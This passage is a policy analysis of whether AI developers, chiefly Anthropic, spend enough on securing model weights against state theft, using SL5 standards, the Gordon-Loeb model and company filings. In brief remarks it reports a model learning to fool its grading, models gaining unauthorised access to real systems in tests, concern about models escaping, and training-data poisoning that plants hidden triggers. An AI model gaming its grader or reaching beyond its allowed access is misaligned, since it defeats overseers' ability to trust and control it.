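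At least some companies can hardly claim not to know what the rest of the draft contains. Its acknowledgements include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and other Anthropic staff. Helping with the draft did not commit them to endorsing all of it.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) weakens the claim that SL5 is impossible. It describes a purpose-built SL5 facility for inference, or running already-trained models. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts, joins them with one-way data links, and uses mathematical proofs to check the most sensitive components. According to RAND, builders could start now with proven technology.

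However, such a facility would have limited connectivity, fixed software and tight restrictions on who could enter. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that it would not suit general use. It also would not protect a model still in training. So as of December 2026, a company could begin building an SL5 facility for one especially dangerous finished model, but could not bring its whole business up to SL5.

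Official standards are less advanced. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, July 2026) is a NIST draft that compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance. It identifies the main threats to an AI data centre's computing environment and offers basic recommendations, but leaves the site perimeter, buildings, power and cooling, supply chain and staff to a separate effort. A state can attack through any of these, so a company could follow the draft completely and still be far from SL4.

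More guidance is coming, and the agenda for a NIST (2026) workshop that month listed talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a government framework for data centre security. Until this work is finished, companies have to adapt general standards that fit AI badly. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the Washington think tank FAI, finds that existing standards do too little to protect checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training and that a thief could also use.

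### Training methods and research findings

Physical limits on outgoing data do little to protect secrets that fit on a page. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore built a separate five-level scale for algorithmic secrets, using the same classes of attacker. They identified 44 possible attack methods. Six of these were new, mainly because people can pass on a training method by talking about it.

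The main defence is to divide up knowledge, so that few employees know a complete secret. The first two levels mostly tighten ordinary company practice. The third adds formal document classification and stronger controls on insiders. At the top two levels, many researchers would feel the limits on travel, communication and remote work more than any protection of the weights, because the weights can stay in a data centre but researchers have to talk to each other.

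A company may reasonably protect its weights and its methods at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2 because it thinks thieves are more interested in the weights. But a company that fears China catching up would find the lower level for methods hard to justify, since a stolen method improves every model the thief builds later.

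AI companies now also hold research findings that a spy agency might want for their own sake. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that, while separately testing unreleased models, their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and that they had promptly reported them to the US government. The findings do not affect NIST's newer post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics.

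The companies will not publish their methods, according to Constantin's *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (2026). They are also restricting access to the research, as Ma's *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (2026) reported. Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Those results did not affect any system in use, so publishing them carried little risk.

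A stolen finding of this kind would be useful to China even if its developers were severely short of chips, because using it would not require running a large model or training a better one. The finding would be far smaller than a set of weights, so the protections for algorithmic secrets would suit it best. But the company would have to guard the weights just as carefully, because someone who stole the unreleased model might be able to use it to make the same discovery.

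Unlike a good training method, a finding that breaks widely used cryptography loses value as governments and companies replace the vulnerable systems. Anthropic and OpenAI said they had moved up the replacement in their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. Until the rest of the world has done the same, such a finding is an obvious candidate for a state's short list of top targets, which implies level 5 protection for the finding and the model that produced it.

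### What it would cost

The published cost estimate for SL5 is very rough. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes that the US government and industry build full-scale SL5 facilities together, and puts the cost at "tens of billions". Nevo led RAND's 2024 study and so knows the requirements well. But the figure is for government-owned facilities, and it does not separate the cost of security from the cost of a data centre that someone might have built anyway.

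The figure still gives a sense of scale. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, reports that American companies plan to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly in AI data centres. If SL5 facilities cost $30 billion over three years and the industry invested $300 billion a year, security would take up about 3% of the total. That would be a lot for one company to pay, but the industry as a whole could afford it.

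The defender would still spend many times more than the attacker, since RAND puts the cost of even a class 5 operation at $1 billion at most. The gap is smaller than this comparison suggests, because a secure facility can protect many models against many attacks over its lifetime, while an attacker pays again for each new operation.

The loss of research speed is harder to estimate, and may matter more to a company in a race. RAND's experts disagreed widely about how much the strictest measures would reduce productivity. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect researchers to notice the burden at level 3, and expect levels 4 and 5 to change how a company works. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) argued that dividing up information as strictly as US intelligence programmes do would have "prohibitive productivity costs". She said that government security clearances would take too long,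 that many irreplaceable engineers are not US citizens, and that few engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert.

These are informed opinions, not measurements. Aschenbrenner chose his figure of a 10% slowdown to make an argument. A company could help settle the question by moving one research team onto an isolated network for a few months and comparing its output with that of a similar team. Without such evidence, it is unsafe to assume either that SL5 would slow research only slightly, as a critic might, or that it would be ruinous, as a company might.

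### Why today's orders are better evidence than today's level

A company that wants SL5 has to plan for it years ahead. Engineers have to put security features into a chip before its design goes to the factory, and Thiergart and colleagues say that developing those features takes years. A customer that waits until the chips are on sale is too late to influence them. IAPS found that it is also simpler and cheaper to include security in a data centre's original design than to add it later, and that some features cannot be added later at all.

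The Task Force wants companies to prepare early without accepting all the restrictions at once. They would be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding they need it. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the group, gives a range of three to six months. In the meantime, researchers could keep working much as they do now.

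There is little time to reach SL5. Thiergart and colleagues expect it to matter most for a company that is close to automating its own AI research, and they note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks SL5 will probably arrive too late without a change of course.

A company's current security level therefore mostly reflects decisions it made years ago. Suppose that two companies are both at SL3 in December 2026, and both say that by the end of 2028 they will have a model that China would do almost anything to steal. To be ready in time, each must start switching on SL5 by the middle of 2028, and by then it needs a suitable building, shielded racks, vetted staff and the right chips. One company has already written the security features into its chip contracts and begun building an isolated site. The other is ordering the same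 equipment as everyone else. Although their security is equally good at that point, only the first company is acting as if it believes its forecast.

As Nevo points out, preparation such as orders of this kind does not in itself slow AI progress. That makes it much harder for a company to refuse with the most common excuse, which is that full SL5 would slow its research and let a domestic competitor win. Preparation still costs money, so a company with no fear of a state would have little reason to pay for it.

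Outsiders will rarely see a chip contract or the plans of a secure building, so a company that wants credit for them will have to publish the relevant terms or let an auditor inspect them. Preparations also don't protect a model until the company activates them, and six months is a long time if a thief is already inside. RAND notes that most intrusions by the most persistent attackers go undiscovered for years, so a company that waits for clear evidence of danger may lock down a model that its rival already has.

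## How much a company that feared theft would choose to spend

SL5 protection might cost tens of billions of dollars. A company could sincerely fear Chinese spies and still be unwilling to pay that much if a theft would cost it less. A fair test therefore needs an estimate of what a company that feared theft would choose to spend, which may be far less than the price of SL5.

### The Gordon-Loeb model

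The usual starting point is a model by two professors at the University of Maryland. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a firm should add to its existing security to protect one set of information. The model uses four quantities:

- L is the money the firm would lose in a theft.
- v is the chance that a theft succeeds if the firm spends nothing new.
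- z is the new spending.
- S(z, v) is the chance that a theft succeeds after that spending.

In the full model, L also includes the probability that someone attempts the theft. A company that says China is after its models implies that this probability is close to 1, so the example below omits it.

With no new spending, the firm can expect to lose vL on average. Spending z lowers this to S(z, v) × L, so the firm should choose the z that makes its net gain as large as possible:

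(v − S(z, v)) × L − z

Each extra dollar spent on security reduces the risk of theft by less than the previous dollar did. The firm should stop adding to its security spending when one more dollar would reduce its expected loss by only a dollar.

Gordon and Loeb proved, for two families of functions for S, that the best z is always less than vL ÷ e, where e is about 2.718, so a firm should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss. *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions* (Ebel and Mitra, 2023) reports that later proofs extended the result to any function in which each extra dollar cuts the remaining risk by a percentage no larger than the previous dollar did.

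The 37% figure is a ceiling, and the best amount to spend is often much lower. It has still become a rule of thumb, and Active Cyber (2026) calls the model a widely applied benchmark for planning security budgets.

### A worked example

The simplest function that Gordon and Loeb studied is

S = v ÷ (az + 1)

where a measures how much security a dollar buys. Suppose that thieves have a 10% chance of stealing a company's best model, and that a is 0.02 per million dollars. The first $50 million of new spending would then halve the chance to 5%, and $150 million would cut it to a quarter of its original value. With this function, the best amount to spend is

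z = (√(vaL) − 1) ÷ a

If a theft would cost the company $10 billion, then vaL is 0.1 × 0.02 × 10,000, or 20. The square root of 20 is about 4.47, so the company should spend (4.47 − 1) ÷ 0.02, or about $174 million. That leaves a 2.2% chance of theft. The spending is about 17% of the $1 billion the company expected to lose before this spending.

Now suppose the same theft would cost everyone, including the company, a total of $100 billion. The best amount to spend rises to about $657 million, which leaves a 0.7% chance of theft.

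These inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured the chance that China could steal a particular model, or how much each extra dollar of security spending reduces that chance. The table shows how the amount a company would choose to spend changes with different assumptions.

| Assumptions | Best spending and remaining risk, counting the company's $10 billion loss | Best spending and remaining risk, counting everyone's $100 billion loss |
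|---|---|---|
| As above | $174 million, 2.2% | $657 million, 0.7% |
| Theft starts at a 50% chance | $450 million, 5% | $1.53 billion, 1.6% |
| Theft starts at a 2% chance | $50 million, 1% | $266 million, 0.3% |
| Each dollar buys a tenth as much security | $207 million, 7.1% | $1.74 billion, 2.2% |
| Each dollar buys a twentieth as much security | Nothing, 10% | $2.16 billion, 3.2% |

The last row is a problem for the test. If security against a state is expensive enough, even the first extra dollar saves the company no more than a dollar, so it has no reason to spend more. A company that sincerely feared China would then have the same budget as one with no fear.

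These sums all come on top of what a company already spends on security. A fair comparison would therefore use the growth in its security spending since it began to fear the rival, rather than its whole security budget.

### Losses that fall on other people

The difference between $174 million and $657 million is due to an externality, a loss that a company causes but others bear. Spending the additional $483 million would reduce everyone's combined expected loss by about $1.5 billion, but the company's own by only about $150 million. A company that counts only its own losses would not spend the extra money, even if it believed everything it said about China.

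The externality is likely to be large for the dangers that companies describe. A company whose model is stolen can keep selling its own copy, though it may lose business to the thief. Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission, in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, that cheap Chinese models already undercut American AI services. But if the Chinese government used a stolen model for surveillance or to attack power grids, most of the harm would fall on people who own no shares in the company.

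RAND's Sella Nevo said in an interview that the biggest worry is someone using a stolen model to do something terrible (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*). If that happened, it would be little comfort that the developer had a better model a few months later. But a newer model might restore much of the developer's business, so the company could recover from a theft that kept harming everyone else.

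A modest budget is therefore weak evidence that a company doesn't believe its warnings. It is better evidence against the claim that the company is racing for the sake of its country or democracy. A company with that motive would count the whole $100 billion when setting its security budget, because preventing the wider harm is supposedly why it is building the model.

RAND's Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American compliance regimes, which set security standards and make firms follow them, in other industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The federal agencies and industry groups that created the regimes believed that market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards, so they used penalties and rewards to make it worthwhile for firms to spend more on security.

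In the Gordon-Loeb model, a penalty for being robbed increases L, the company's own loss from a theft. If a theft also cost the AI company $20 billion in cancelled government contracts and other public support, L would rise to $30 billion and the company's optimal spending would rise from $174 million to about $337 million.

The study supports, but does not prove, the idea that firms underspend on security. Mitch and colleagues chose industries that already had compliance regimes, so their cases could not include an industry where the market had worked well enough without one. The study also reports what the regimes' founders believed, which is weaker evidence than data on what firms spent before and after the regimes began. Still, some founders were industry groups, which had less reason than a regulator to exaggerate the problem.

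Mitch and colleagues also compared four approaches to AI security. They expected standards set by law to give the best protection against states, but also to burden the industry most. An industry-run certification scheme would probably have weaker standards, since strict ones would discourage companies from joining. Making standards a condition of selling to the government would fall in between, and self-regulation would leave protection uneven.

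People who advise Congress have made similar arguments. RAND's president, Matheny, said at a 2023 Senate hearing that the government should concentrate on market failures and on problems only it has the authority to solve, and gave security requirements for the leading AI labs as one example (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Lohn, who leads a research team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, called for mandatory federal standards in April 2026. As a way to spare smaller firms, Lohn pointed to a California law that covers developers with very large computing budgets or at least $500 million in revenue.

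Lohn also wanted Congress to require developers to prove they can protect their technology before they receive public help, such as energy and water infrastructure, financing for data centres, or relief from copyright and privacy rules. Companies have warned about China when asking for some of this help, and under this condition they could be refused it if their security was weak. The condition would also be easier to enforce than a penalty after a theft, because theft by a state may go unnoticed for years.

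### When a little security buys almost nothing

In the worked example, even the first dollar of new spending makes a theft less likely. That assumption is reasonable for a company with careless password habits, but less so if the thief is a state. A state can look for whatever weakness remains, so a company may spend a lot on its network without making a theft much less likely.

Some protections also have large fixed costs that a company must pay before it gets any benefit. An isolated data centre is of little use until it has walls, guards and suitable hardware. Gordon and Loeb assumed there were no new fixed costs of this kind, but noted that a firm would invest nothing if such costs were high enough.

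In the worked example, spending $174 million leaves the company about $600 million better off than spending nothing. If it first had to pay more than $600 million for a building that gave no protection by itself, it would be better off buying no new security. If everyone's losses were counted, the project would be worthwhile with fixed costs of up to about $8.6 billion. With fixed costs between those two figures, a company that counted only its own losses would not build, even though everyone else would want it to.

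The 37% ceiling also depends on the shape of S. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson credits Kjell Hausken with the first exceptions to the ceiling. In one of Hausken's examples, the first dollars buy little protection and later ones buy more, until the returns start to fall. That pattern seems to fit building defences against a state better than the function in the worked example does.

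Willemson then showed that the ceiling can fail even under Gordon and Loeb's own assumptions. When a fixed sum of money can remove almost all of the risk, the best spending can approach 50% of the expected loss. It can approach 100% if we also drop a technical condition about how smoothly the risk falls.

The second result is easiest to see when each dollar of spending reduces the risk by nearly the same amount. Suppose a company expects to lose $1 billion to theft and could eliminate the risk for $950 million. Each dollar it spends saves about $1.05, so it should keep spending until the risk is gone.

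No one has shown which function describes the theft of an AI model. So critics cannot call a company insincere for spending less than 37% of its expected loss, and a company cannot use that figure to prove that it is spending enough.

In Gordon and Loeb's second family of functions, information that is already very exposed is so expensive to protect that it may be best not to try. They give the example of a firm that is trying to sell one of its divisions, where so many people may know about the sale that monitoring all of them would cost too much. In another example, with $400,000 at stake, a firm should spend money only if the chance of a breach is between about 10% and 70%.

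Some algorithmic secrets may be too hard to protect. If hundreds of researchers already know a training method and it takes two sentences to explain, a company could reasonably stop trying to keep it secret and concentrate on protecting its model weights. The company has much less reason to neglect a new method that only a dozen people know.

Gordon and Loeb did not intend their model for national assets or catastrophic losses. It assumes the firm is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about the average outcome. Such a firm would treat a 1% chance of losing $100 billion the same as a certain loss of $1 billion. Most people would pay extra to avoid a disaster, and Gordon and Loeb say a more cautious firm should spend more on security. Therefore, $657 million is probably too low for a company that thinks a theft could decide who dominates the century.

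### A thief who responds to the defences

The Gordon-Loeb model assumes that the chance of theft depends only on the victim's precautions. But spies can decide whether a target is worth another attempt, based on what they would gain and the resources it would take.

The training costs a thief avoids are a rough measure of the gain, and Nevo added in the 2024 interview that the thief would probably save a lot on talent and infrastructure too. Training costs have grown quickly since GPT-4. CSIS's *Protecting Our Edge* cites reports that GPT-5 cost more than $2 billion to develop, and says that the cost of developing new models has tended to grow by a factor of 2.4 a year. RAND's limit for a class 4 operation is $10 million, so a thief who would otherwise have to spend $2 billion could break even if only one in 200 such operations succeeded.

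But the cost of building a model may be a poor guide to what it is worth to China. Lohn, like Brookings, sees Chinese developers as competing mainly to get their models adopted, so the most capable model may be worth less to them. The Chinese government also blocks American AI services and may fear hidden behaviour in foreign models. Lohn cites research showing that someone can plant a hidden trigger in a model by adding as few as 250 documents to its training data.

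However, China may want some things it could not easily build. When Lohn testified, Anthropic was not letting the public test its Mythos model, so Lohn said China would have to steal it to learn what the model could do. AI companies also held lists of thousands of unfixed software flaws, which would be valuable to any spy agency. Lohn concluded that China's reasons to steal American AI had been limited until recently but were growing.

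Ebel and Mitra added a calculating attacker to the Gordon-Loeb model. The defender first chooses how much to spend. The attacker then sees how strong the defences are and decides how many times to try. Each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability s, and a success is worth G. If the attacker makes y attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − s)^y

Even one attempt is not worth making if s is below 1 − e^(−c/G), which is very close to c ÷ G when the prize, G, is much larger than the cost, c. Ebel and Mitra call the spending needed to lower s to this threshold the "price of deterrence".

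Their formulas change the worked example a great deal. Suppose the 10% in that example is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, each attempt costs the thief $10 million, and the model is worth $2 billion to the thief. If the company spends nothing new, the thief's best plan is to make about 29 attempts, which together have a 95% chance of success. If the company spends $174 million, each attempt has only a 2.2% chance, but the thief responds by making about 67 attempts and still has a 78% chance of getting the model.

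To deter this thief, the company would have to reduce the chance that an attempt succeeds to below 0.5%, which would cost about $950 million. That is more than five times what the original model recommended, but it would be worth spending even for a company that counted only its own $10 billion loss. Ebel and Mitra found more generally that defenders facing a calculating attacker should usually spend much more than the Gordon-Loeb model suggests.

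The numbers depend on the model's assumptions. One is that a company learns nothing from failed attempts, but real defenders would probably notice some of 67 operations and fix the weaknesses they exposed. A state may also care more about military advantage than about money, which would make it harder to deter.

An attempt could also cost less than $10 million. Nevo said that Chinese regulations require researchers and organisations with any presence in China to report the software flaws they find to the government, which passes them on to its hackers. That gives China a cheap supply of flaws that the software's makers may not have had time to fix.

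A company can sometimes deter theft by making the stolen model less valuable to the thief, rather than by making the theft less likely to succeed. According to Lohn, leaked Anthropic code included a routine for poisoning models built to copy its product. The routine was aimed at imitators, but thieves might also value stolen weights less if they feared a hidden trap. In the worked example, halving the model's value to the thief would cut the cost of deterrence from about $950 million to about $450 million.

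Quick repairs are less useful against the theft of weights than against attacks that manipulate an AI system through its inputs. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) models the second kind of attack, with a defender who can spend money on finding weaknesses early or on repairing the system faster after an attack. Faster repair limits the damage in the model because it shortens the time the attacker has control. But once someone has copied a file of weights, fixing the weakness they used will not get the file back, so almost all useful spending has to come before the theft.

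If the thief wants the model badly enough, a company may rationally give up on deterrence. Suppose the model is worth $50 billion to China and everything else in the example stays the same. Deterrence would then cost about $25 billion, which is more than the $10 billion the company itself would lose from a theft. Spending less would hardly reduce the chance of theft, so the company's cheapest choice would be to buy no new security. Deterrence would still be worthwhile for everyone together, since they would lose $100 billion.

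That supports Nevo's proposal that government and industry build SL5 together. A company in this position could sincerely fear theft and still have an ordinary security budget. But it would have good reason to ask the government early and persistently to share the cost, because asking would be cheap compared with paying for deterrence.

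## Measuring the money, staff, time and sales given up

In the worked example, a company that feared theft would add about $174 million to its security spending, or about $950 million if it wanted to deter a thief who keeps trying. Companies rarely publish their actual security spending, but outsiders can look at what companies tell investors, how many people they assign to security, how long they have delayed their own work, and which customers they have turned away.

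### What company accounts reveal

Anthropic gave outsiders an unusually good look at an AI developer's finances when it prepared to sell shares to the public. The main document is its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, on 26 October. A week later, Anthropic filed an amendment with results to the end of September.

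Investors can sue over misleading statements in such a filing, which gives companies a reason to be accurate. But fear of lawsuits also leads companies to list every risk they can think of. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, put the risk section at about 94 of roughly 300 pages. Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*, reports that the risks include theft and that the filing describes model weights as high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage. Almost any AI developer's lawyers would add that warning, so it is weak evidence of how worried Anthropic's managers are. However, Anthropic cannot say later that it had never considered state spies.

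The filing is more useful for its computing figures, which give a sense of what the company can afford. The table's half-year figures come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and the later ones come from Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). The last three rows are illustrative security costs from the earlier examples.

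| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Computing and infrastructure, first half of 2025 | $2.3 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure, first half of 2026 | $8.9 billion |
| Computing on short-term contracts, July to September 2026 | $5.0 billion |
| Purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing | $895.4 billion |
| Best new security spending in the worked example | $174 million |
| Deterring a persistent thief in the worked example | $950 million |
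| SL5 facilities, at an assumed price | $30 billion |

In early 2026, Anthropic was spending on computing at a rate of almost $18 billion a year. Another $174 million for security would have been about 1% of that, and $950 million about 5%.

The short-term contracts show that Anthropic will pay extra for speed, since the amended filing says this computing costs significantly more than computing booked years ahead. If the premium was 25%, Anthropic paid an extra $1 billion in three months, more than it would cost to deter the thief in the worked example. The comparison is a little unfair, because extra computing lets a company serve more customers and earn the money back, but it suggests that Anthropic could have afforded the security.

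Anthropic also has plenty of cash. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. A $30 billion SL5 programme would use almost a quarter of that, and Anthropic has promised its computing suppliers far more than it holds. It could therefore reasonably say that SL5 was too expensive to pay for alone, but it could hardly say the same about spending a few hundred million dollars.

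Anthropic's legal form also weakens the excuse that a company must ignore losses that fall on other people. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. According to the filing, the co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust with financially disinterested trustees can choose a majority of the board. Investors would therefore struggle to make the company spend less on security. None of this obliges Anthropic to spend more, but its managers are freer than most to take losses to others into account in full.

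Since the end of 2023, the SEC has required public companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta to include a cybersecurity section in their annual reports, describing how they manage the risk and who oversees it. The rule does not require them to disclose how much they spend. Anthropic will have to include the same section in its first annual report, where it could volunteer a figure.

Some banks have voluntarily disclosed their security spending. In an April 2019 letter to shareholders, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, wrote that the bank spent nearly $600 million a year on cybersecurity and had more than 3,000 employees working on it. The spending was roughly half a percent of the bank's revenue. The same share of Anthropic's revenue, at its rate for the third quarter of 2026, would be about $370 million a year. Equal shares of revenue could buy very different protection,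 because a bank has to spread its security money over branches, payment systems and millions of accounts, while an AI developer has a few extremely valuable files.

### Why a security budget can mislead

In August 2021, after a meeting at the White House, Google promised to invest $10 billion in cybersecurity over five years, and Microsoft promised $20 billion. Part of Google's money was for securing open-source software, and part of Microsoft's was for security products it sells. Nobody could tell from the totals how much of the money would help stop a spy from copying a model.

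Renting computers makes a developer's security spending look too small, because the rental price normally covers the data centre's guards and locks and some of its network defences. Anthropic has committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud, according to Rijo, so part of what it pays for security appears in its accounts as computing. At Google, the same guards protect its own models and its cloud customers' data, so any division of their wages between the two is arbitrary.

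Some of the best protections cost little money. For example, when a company takes away an employee's access to the weights, it mostly gives up convenience. A company could therefore be well protected on a small budget or waste a large one.

A more useful figure would be a company's annual spending on protecting its weights and algorithmic secrets, counted the same way for several years. Critics could then see whether spending grew after the company began warning about China. An auditor could check the figure without publishing details that would help a thief.

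### Staff

An engineer who works on security is not building something else, so staff numbers avoid some of these accounting problems.

Around the end of 2023, Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, told VentureBeat that protecting the model weights took up almost half of his thinking time and got more of the company's security resources than anything else. His team was small, in a company of roughly 300 employees. Clinton said Anthropic worried less about losing valuable property than about the technology reaching people who would misuse it.

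Anthropic said in *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) that around 8% of its employees worked in "security-adjacent areas" by May 2024. It expected the share to grow as its models became more valuable to attackers. JPMorgan's 3,000 security staff were a little more than 1% of its workforce, though a bank also employs many people to serve customers in branches.

The 8% figure is very weak evidence that Anthropic was preparing for Chinese intelligence. Anthropic did not define "security-adjacent", which could include people who work on privacy or block abusive customers. It also said that the surge in effort was for defending against non-state attackers, which suggests that it took criminals and competitors seriously.

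A low figure could also mean that a company cannot find enough good security engineers, which would make it appear less worried than it is. Clinton said that AI security experts did not exist, so Anthropic was looking for excellent security engineers who could learn quickly. Constantin reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have hired from US intelligence agencies, which is one way around the shortage.

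Anthropic made a much larger sacrifice in early April 2026. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the security team began directing a company-wide effort to harden the company's defences, which took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams paused most new features. Some researchers moved to safeguards and security from pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training a model, or from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards successful behaviour. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

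Anthropic said it had acted because its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Employees were also using autonomous AI agents on a scale its monitoring could not handle, and each new piece of infrastructure needed protection.

The engineers' pay was probably a small part of the cost. At $1 million a year each, 150 engineers would cost the company about $38 million for three months. The features they did not build may have been worth much more, but that loss is hard to find in the accounts. Anthropic's revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second, when the pause took place. Growth slowed in the third quarter, but Mowshowitz attributed this mainly to customers' dislike of some recent models, problems with data retention and a strong new model from OpenAI.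 Sales might still have grown faster without the pause.

Fear of theft explains only part of the reassignment. Paying customers also want reliability and privacy. Anthropic was worried about its own models escaping its systems too, which would justify much of the same work even if there were no foreign spies. It did not say how many of the 150 people reassigned worked on each task.

The timing partly supports both sides. Anthropic described the effort on 31 August, a month after disclosing that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, so it had an obvious reason to present itself as careful. But the effort began almost four months before that disclosure. It also began before May, when Anthropic published *2028*, its paper on competition with China, so the company was not simply trying to live up to that paper.

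Anthropic's reassignment of 150 engineers to security is fairly good evidence that it feared well-resourced thieves. The company gave up research time and product work, and one result was that fewer people and programs had standing access to systems containing model weights. The main weakness of this evidence is that the reassignment was temporary, while a state can keep trying to steal weights for years. It would help to know how many of the engineers stayed in security.

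### Time

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The delay was meant to improve security and alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend). Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

This went further than some readers of the October filing expected. Mowshowitz had understood it to mean that Anthropic would not slow down alone and wanted the whole industry to slow down together. Six weeks also sounds like a lot for a company that wants America to lead by 12 to 24 months, since it is 6% to 12% of that lead.

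The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a far smaller effect. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), it estimated that the training delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. One likely reason is that Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, so it could still improve its methods while the large training run was on hold. If the estimate is right, Anthropic lost very little of any lead over China. It may have lost more ground to OpenAI, because customers can switch as soon as a better model comes out.

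The delay could also have benefited Anthropic. A few months earlier, it had been so short of computing power that it paid extra for $5 billion worth, and computers that are not training a model can often serve customers instead. The company may also have needed the time to comply with its own safety rules. According to Rijo, the amended filing warned that the company might "imminently" reach a threshold in those rules for AI that dramatically speeds up progress. Following a self-imposed rule still deserves some credit, but this rule addresses a danger that would exist even if China had no AI industry.

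Anthropic had already given up time in 2026 for reasons that had little to do with theft. In February, it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to fool its grading. In April, it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks it uses in training, for roughly a month while it repaired faulty ones. These decisions are evidence that the company will slow down to make its models safer, but neither critics nor defenders should count them as measures against spies.

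The November delay would be stronger evidence if Anthropic had said which security measures had to be ready before training could start. Outsiders could then ask in January whether those measures were ready.

### Sales

Anthropic gave up sales in September 2025, when it barred companies with majority Chinese ownership from using its models. It already refused customers in China, but Chinese companies could still buy access through foreign subsidiaries. The new rule covered any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in countries Anthropic does not serve. According to The Decoder, it also applied to access through cloud providers and could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba.

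Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reports that an Anthropic executive told the Financial Times the rule would reduce revenue by "the low hundreds of millions of dollars". The executive accepted that some of the business would go to competitors.

If the loss was $200 million a year, it was substantial for Anthropic at the time. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was about $1.4 billion, and at that rate the loss was almost 4% of annual sales. A year later its revenue was twelve times higher, and $200 million would have been about 0.3%, although sales to Chinese-owned companies would probably have grown too.

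Anthropic said the rule was meant to prevent misuse. It warned that Chinese-owned subsidiaries could use its models to build applications that ultimately served "adversarial military and intelligence services", according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Commercial motives could have led to the same rule, since some of the excluded companies build competing models and might have distilled Anthropic's. The rule also fitted Amodei's public support for technology sanctions on China, which Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) mentions, and may have earned the company goodwill in Washington. The estimate of lost revenue came from an Anthropic executive, who had a reason to make the loss sound large.

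A ban on Chinese-owned customers is also hard to enforce, and mainly excludes those who are honest about their ownership. Five months later, Anthropic accused Chinese developers of distillation, allegedly through fraudulent accounts. In its share-sale filing, Anthropic also acknowledges that outsiders have got around its controls and that it has reported some of its own failures to comply with export rules, according to Zhou.

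Even so, the rule fits the fears of copying and misuse fairly well, and Anthropic gave up revenue that its competitors were free to take. The rule is much weaker evidence of a fear of theft, since a company could exclude every Chinese customer and still guard its weights poorly.

Sales lost under government orders are not evidence of what a developer believes. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company suspended all customer access to them until the restrictions ended. The suspension may have been expensive, but Anthropic did not choose it.

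Supporting export controls on chips is a choice, but it often costs an American AI developer little. The controls hold back its Chinese competitors and may leave more chips for American buyers, so a company with no fear of China could support them for profit. They may cost Anthropic something, since it warns in its filing that changes to chip restrictions could affect the price of its computing power. A company's support for limits on its own exports would be better evidence of fear, because the company would bear most of the cost.

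### Open weights

When a company publishes a model's weights, it gives everyone, including China, the file that weight security is supposed to protect. Meta has done this many times. VentureBeat recounts that the weights of Meta's first Llama model leaked in March 2023, and that the company openly released the weights of Llama 2 that July. A year later, Zuckerberg argued that China would steal closed models anyway. Meta has continued to publish some of its models since then, including Muse Glimmer in August 2026.

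These releases suggest that Meta would rather let everyone have the models, including the Chinese army, than keep them to itself. That makes sense if it thinks the models are not very dangerous or that China would get them anyway. Meta also has less to lose than most AI companies, because it makes nearly all its money from advertising rather than from selling access to models.

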